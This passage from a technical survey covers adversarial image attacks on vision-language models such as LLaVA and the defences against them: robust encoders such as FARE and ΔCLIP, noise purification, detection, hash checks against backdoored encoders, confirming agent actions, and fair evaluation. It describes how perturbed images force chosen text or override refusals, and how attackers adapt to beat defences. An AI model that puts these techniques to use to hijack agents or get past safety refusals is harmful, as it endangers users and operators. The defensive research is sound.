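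‖Δg‖ ≥ σ · ‖Δz‖ − ε,

where σ is the smallest singular value of A, as in the bound that Mei and colleagues proved for the projector, and ε limits how much the unexplained part can change. This guarantees very little if σ is close to zero or ε is large. With about 35% of the variation unexplained, ε could well be large, especially for a patch that looks like nothing in the ordinary pictures. The physical and simulated tests are therefore better evidence of transfer than the inequality.

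Both robot studies tested only attacks meant to make the robot fail, not to make it perform a chosen movement. That is less control than an attacker had over the shopping agents, but a failing robot can still drop what it is holding or hit someone. Assessors should therefore treat even an attack that can only cause errors in a robot as a safety problem.

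## Protecting the encoder and testing the protection

A developer whose system contains an exposed encoder can replace it with one that reacts less to small pixel changes. The usual way to make such an encoder is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the right output anyway. This helps a lot, but it costs some accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't stop every attack. (Dyslexify and Safe-CLIP also change the encoder for protection, but against misleading words and unsafe scenes.)

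### Robust CLIP

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced the method that most later work builds on or competes with, called FARE. Let E₀ be the original encoder, which stays frozen, and E a copy in training. For each image x, FARE minimises

max ‖E(x + d) − E₀(x)‖², over all changes d with every |dᵢ| ≤ ε.

Each training step first searches for the pixel change that moves the new encoder's features furthest from the original features of the clean image, then adjusts the new encoder's weights to bring the features back. Because the allowed changes include no change at all (d = 0), a low loss also keeps the features of clean images close to where they were. The new encoder can therefore be used in LLaVA without retraining the projector or the language model.

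FARE needs no labels. Schlarmann and colleagues ran it for two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the computation that went into training CLIP. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to classify attacked ImageNet pictures correctly, which can distort features that the ImageNet class names don't depend on. LLaVA's captioning score on clean COCO images fell from 115.5 to 102.4 with FARE and to 88.3 with TeCoA.

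The formula compares whole-image vectors, but LLaVA-1.5 uses patch vectors instead. The patch vectors evidently benefit anyway, presumably because the same layers produce both. A version that compared patch vectors might suit LLaVA better.

### Accuracy lost and accuracy kept

The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2, the set of general questions, with three encoders. The attacks optimise through the whole model.

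| Encoder | Clean images | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

In the last row, at a budget of 4/255, the swap lowers accuracy on clean images by 6.2 percentage points, from 74.5% to 68.3%, and raises accuracy on attacked images by 30.5 points. Even after the swap, attacks cut the model's accuracy by more than half.

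Whether this is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of all images is attacked, the two encoders have the same overall accuracy when

6.2 · (1 − p) = 30.5 · p,

which gives p ≈ 17%. For the encoder trained at 2/255 the figure is about 11%. Few systems receive that many altered images, so average accuracy is rarely a good reason to harden an encoder. A better reason is that attackers choose which answers to corrupt, and one wrong purchase or command can cost more than many misread photographs.

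The loss in accuracy also varies with the task. LLaVA's score on questions about text in images fell from 37.1% to 27.6%, a loss of about a quarter. CLIP's accuracy as a standalone classifier of satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. A developer should therefore measure the loss on the system's own images. The choice of training images may matter too. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applied FARE to encoders for world models, which predict how a scene will change, and found it important to train on images from the task instead of a generic set like ImageNet.

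FARE does much better against attacks that try to make the model produce an exact text. At 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA produce the attacker's text in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP, but in none with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. They also tested images meant to override refusals. At 16/255, the model gave harmful answers to 24 of 40 requests with the original CLIP and 15 with FARE. Without an attack, it gave 12 with the original CLIP and 13 with FARE. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate the protection.

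### Stronger encoders

FARE has to keep the new features close to CLIP's. Recent work either relaxes that constraint or drops it.

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) relaxes FARE-style feature matching, which penalises Δᵀ · Δ, where Δ is the change in an image's normalised feature vector. That penalty treats all directions alike. TRAG, the paper's method, penalises Δᵀ · M · Δ, where the matrix M gives more weight to directions in which CLIP's text vectors move when the words change slightly. On 16 classification sets, a small CLIP model with TRAG averaged 59.6% accuracy on clean images and 35.1% under attack at 2/255, compared with 57.1% and 29.3% for FARE and 65.6% and 0.4% for the original model.

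TRAG also trains on ImageNet's labels, and ImageNet is one of the 16 test sets. Leaving ImageNet out of the results reduces TRAG's lead over FARE from 2.5 to 1.7 points on clean images and from 5.8 to 5.0 under attack, so most of the gain comes from the other sets. However, directions that hardly affect CLIP's text matching may still carry details that LLaVA uses, so classification results are only a rough guide to how well TRAG fits an existing vision-language model. Cui, Guan and Zhang report that the benefits extend to captioning and question answering.

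For LLaVA itself, the gains from better fine-tuning have been small. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add a term that pulls attacked images towards their captions. At 4/255, this raised the average captioning score from FARE's 30.6 to 32.7 and accuracy on questions from 23.6% to 24.5%. On clean images, the captioning score fell from 82.7 to 80.8 and accuracy from 48.1% to 47.5%. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, train a FARE-style encoder and a TeCoA-style one side by side and merge their weights, because the FARE-style encoder tends to be more robust on new classes and the TeCoA-style one on the classes it trained on.

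The large improvements came from using adversarial training from the start. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style encoder, ΔCLIP, this way on web images, which took about a week on a large cluster. They then trained LLaVA to use ΔCLIP, with or without further attacks during this training.

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions: clean / 4/255 / 8/255 | VQAv2: clean / 4/255 / 8/255 |
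|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 71.5 / 0.3 / 0.0% |
| FARE | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 66.4 / 30.5 / 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 74.8 / 59.6 / 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, with attacks up to 8/255 while training LLaVA | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 69.5 / 61.0 / 52.4% |

ΔCLIP seems to beat the original CLIP even on clean questions, probably because it reads larger images. It scored 75.9% on VQAv2, an impressively small drop from the 76.6% scored by a CLIP model that reads images of the same size.

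ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the CLIP model that FARE starts from, so size could explain part of its lead. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) avoids this problem by using AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder of CLIP's size that was also adversarially trained on web images and captions. The next table gives the paper's averages over two captioning and four question-answering sets, under a strong whole-model attack at 8/255.

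| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Captions: clean / attacked | Questions: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.6 / 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 14.2% |
| Encoder with adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 / 7.3 | 36.6 / 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with attacks while training LLaVA | 92.1 / 43.5 | 49.4 / 30.2% |

Malik and colleagues attribute the gap between FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L to large-scale training with both images and text. Size can't explain the gap, and the third row supports their explanation, although that encoder is also smaller. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) similarly found, on a smaller scale, that adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP on web images and their captions improved its robustness, while the same kind of training on ImageNet did not. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) also puts large robust encoders into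 LLaVA, and some of its published examples show better captions for blurred photographs than FARE gives.

The researchers trained LLaVA's other components to work with ΔCLIP and AdvXLCLIP-L, so a company that wanted to put either encoder into a finished product would have to repeat that training. It also can't keep the ordinary encoder and harden only the other components. When Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA during training but kept the ordinary CLIP, the average captioning score fell to 54.8 on clean images and was still zero on attacked ones. *Double Visual Defense* reports that the same experiment produced a completely broken model.

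### Treating the image before encoding

Pixel attacks depend on many small, coordinated changes, so disturbing those changes may weaken the attack. A system can do this by compressing the picture, resizing it or adding random noise. These methods need no training and do not change the encoder's weights.

Malik and colleagues added noise to images before they reached the ordinary CLIP encoder in LLaVA. This raised LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the hardened models, with little loss on clean images. They suggest that an attacked image's features are unstable, and that noise moves them back towards the original ones. The average cosine similarity between attacked and clean features, measured after the projector, rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as they added noise.

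The improvement persisted when the attacker knew about the noise and optimised the picture over many noisy copies. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't extend to attackers with full knowledge of the defence, and they recommend noise only as a practical protection against less informed attackers.

Other methods compute a correction for each image. One of these, a counterattack, adds a second pixel change to undo the effect of the attacker's. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a method raised CLIP's average accuracy under attack from 0.07% to 56.86% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by only 1.1 points. That looks far better than FARE, but the comparison is fair only if the attack targeted the defended system and not plain CLIP. According to *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), an earlier counterattack method gives limited protection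 against strong attacks, and an alternative that adjusts the prompt for each image takes a lot of computing time and memory.

The size of a correction also has to suit the strength of the attack. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) shows that existing defences degrade sharply as attacks get stronger, because developers tune the correction for a narrow range of attack budgets and can't know which budget an attacker will use.

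### Using several encoders

To test the intuition that two different encoders are harder to fool than one, Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA the outputs of two encoders at once. The robust one was AdvXL-G, a large, adversarially trained encoder.

| Encoders | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 |
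| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 |
| AdvXL-G and another robust encoder | 108.9 | 94.4 |

Each pair of encoders is about as vulnerable to attack as its weaker member. A likely reason is that the language model learns to rely on CLIP because its features are more informative on clean images, so an attacker only has to corrupt those features. Adding an ordinary encoder to a robust one therefore restores accuracy on clean images but removes nearly all the protection.

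These attackers knew both encoders. Using two different encoders could help more if the system answered once with each and stopped when the answers disagreed, instead of merging their features. An image prepared on CLIP alone would then probably fail, because such images barely changed the captions from AdvXL-G. But attackers can prepare an image on several encoders at once, which is how the best attacks on commercial models work.

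### Detection, provenance and confirmation

Attacked features are unstable, so a system can also detect them by encoding an image with and without noise and flagging it if the features move unusually far. ReACT-CLIP compares the movement under weak and strong noise to decide whether to intervene and how strongly.

This kind of detection doesn't combine well with a hardened encoder. In the hardened model that Malik and colleagues tested, noise moved the features of clean and attacked images by similar amounts, which left little difference to detect. An attacker who knows about the detector can also look for a change to the image that keeps its features stable under noise.

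Noise and detectors for altered pictures aren't designed for an encoder that arrives with a backdoor. The first protection against such an encoder is to download the file from its original publisher and compare its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file, with the published one. A match shows that nobody changed the file after publication, but not that the publisher's copy is clean. If the developer has a trusted copy of the same encoder, comparing the weights will reveal any change. Benchmark scores aren't a substitute for these checks, since Liu and Zhang's tampered encoder barely lowered them.

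A hardened encoder is a new file from another supplier, so it needs the same check. In principle, FARE training might also weaken a backdoor with a faint trigger, because it penalises any small pixel change that moves the features far. For this to work, the training budget would have to be at least as large as the trigger's, and the training search would have to find the trigger. Liu and Zhang allowed their trigger to change pixels by 8/255, twice the budget FARE usually trains with.

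For agents, asking the user to confirm purchases, deletions and commands limits the damage when every other protection fails. The confirmation should show the exact action the software is about to take, including details such as the item and price of a purchase. A summary written by the model isn't enough, because the altered image may have distorted the summary too. Confirmation would have exposed the unwanted file copy in AgentHijack before it happened. It can't help someone who only reads a false caption, and a robot can't ask before every movement.

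### How to test a defence fairly

Many of the strong results above depend on what the attacker knows. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the standard test for defences that act on each image as it arrives, in which researchers attack plain CLIP and then give the altered images to the defended version. This represents an attacker who has downloaded CLIP but doesn't know about the defence, so the results are little guide to how the defence would perform against someone who does. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) warns that such defences are still vulnerable to attacks designed around them. Some protection may survive, as *ATAC* (2025) reports for a method that corrects CLIP's features directly.

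The same issue affects hardened encoders. Malik and colleagues prepared adversarial images at 8/255 on LLaVA with the original CLIP and showed them to LLaVA with FARE, which scored 114.1 on captioning, close to its 117.9 on clean images. When they prepared the images on the FARE version, its score fell to 19.1. Schlarmann and colleagues have published FARE's weights, so a developer who uses them should assume that attackers will prepare images on the FARE version.

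A fair test therefore includes the defence in the attacker's calculations. If the defence is random, the attacker should optimise over many random draws. The attack also has to be strong enough. FARE's average captioning score at 8/255 was 39.0 under a standard attack but 13.0 under the ensemble that Malik and colleagues used. That ensemble optimises against several correct captions, then attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. Under this stronger attack, rewording the prompt hardly helped a model with the ordinary CLIP, although it had looked useful in earlier work.

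Whole-model attacks are the hardest test of the final answer, but the evaluation should also include encoder-only attacks. FARE trains the encoder to protect the whole-image vector, so attacks that move the patch vectors, such as VEAttack and TokRA, might find weaknesses that an attack optimised for one answer would miss.

Testing only at the training budget can also be misleading. At 4/255, no attempt to force exact wording on FARE succeeded. At 16/255, *Double Visual Defense* reports that 65.0% of attempts on FARE succeeded, compared with 3.3% on its own most robust model. The two newer studies disagree about 8/255. *Double Visual Defense* found that 1.7% of attempts on FARE succeeded, while Malik and colleagues found that most did. Malik and colleagues ran the attack for twice as many steps and retrained FARE for larger images, which give the attacker more pixels to change. Either difference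 could have affected the results, but the gap is large enough that neither figure should be relied on alone.

It helps to keep raising the attacker's budget until the defence fails. With no limit, an attacker could replace the photograph with a different one, so every defence must eventually fail. If accuracy stays level as the budget grows, the attack is probably too weak to test the defence.

Finally, a model with a low attack success rate can still be useless. At 16/255, TeCoA resisted forced wording better than FARE, though 26.7% of attempts against it succeeded. But at 4/255, where neither model ever produced the attacker's text, TeCoA's captions scored 65.2 and FARE's scored 80.4. *Double Visual Defense* suggests that the TeCoA model tends to answer without much regard to the picture, which makes it hard for anyone to control. Tests should report answer quality alongside the attack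 success rate.

### Is a hardened encoder harder to steer?

There seems to be no published test of activation steering on a hardened encoder, so whether hardening protects against it has to be inferred from how the methods work. Adversarial training limits how far changed pixels can move the features. Steering changes the activations directly instead of the pixels, so whether the training protects against it depends on where the change is added.

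An edit to the vectors that LLaVA's projector receives should work about as well after the encoder is hardened, because the edit comes after all the hardened layers. If the developer has replaced only the encoder, the projector and language model will treat the shift in nearly the same way as before. An edit in the middle of the encoder could need to be stronger, because the later layers may have learned to suppress unusual activations.

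Directions and SAEs made for the original encoder may not fit the new one perfectly. Morelli and colleagues lost a third of their SAE's active features, even though their training penalized changes to CLIP's vectors much as FARE does. Training on attacks, which they didn't do, may change the features more. ΔCLIP has no original encoder to match, so it would need an SAE of its own.

Hardening could also make features easier to interpret. *Double Visual Defense* reports that when its most robust models were attacked at 16/255, parts of the attacker's text became visible in the altered pictures. With the ordinary CLIP, the changes looked like noise. This suggests that the hardened encoder responds more to patterns that people can also see, so its SAE units might be easier to name, though they might not steer the model better.

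The experiment would need fairly modest resources. Researchers could put CLIP and FARE into the same LLaVA model, train an SAE on each, and repeat the one-word test on a random sample of units. The edits should be the same fraction of each encoder's typical vector length, with random directions as a control. Running the test at a middle layer and the output layer would show whether layers hardened against altered pixels also resist edits. The steerability score of Joseph and colleagues would allow the same comparison without a language model.
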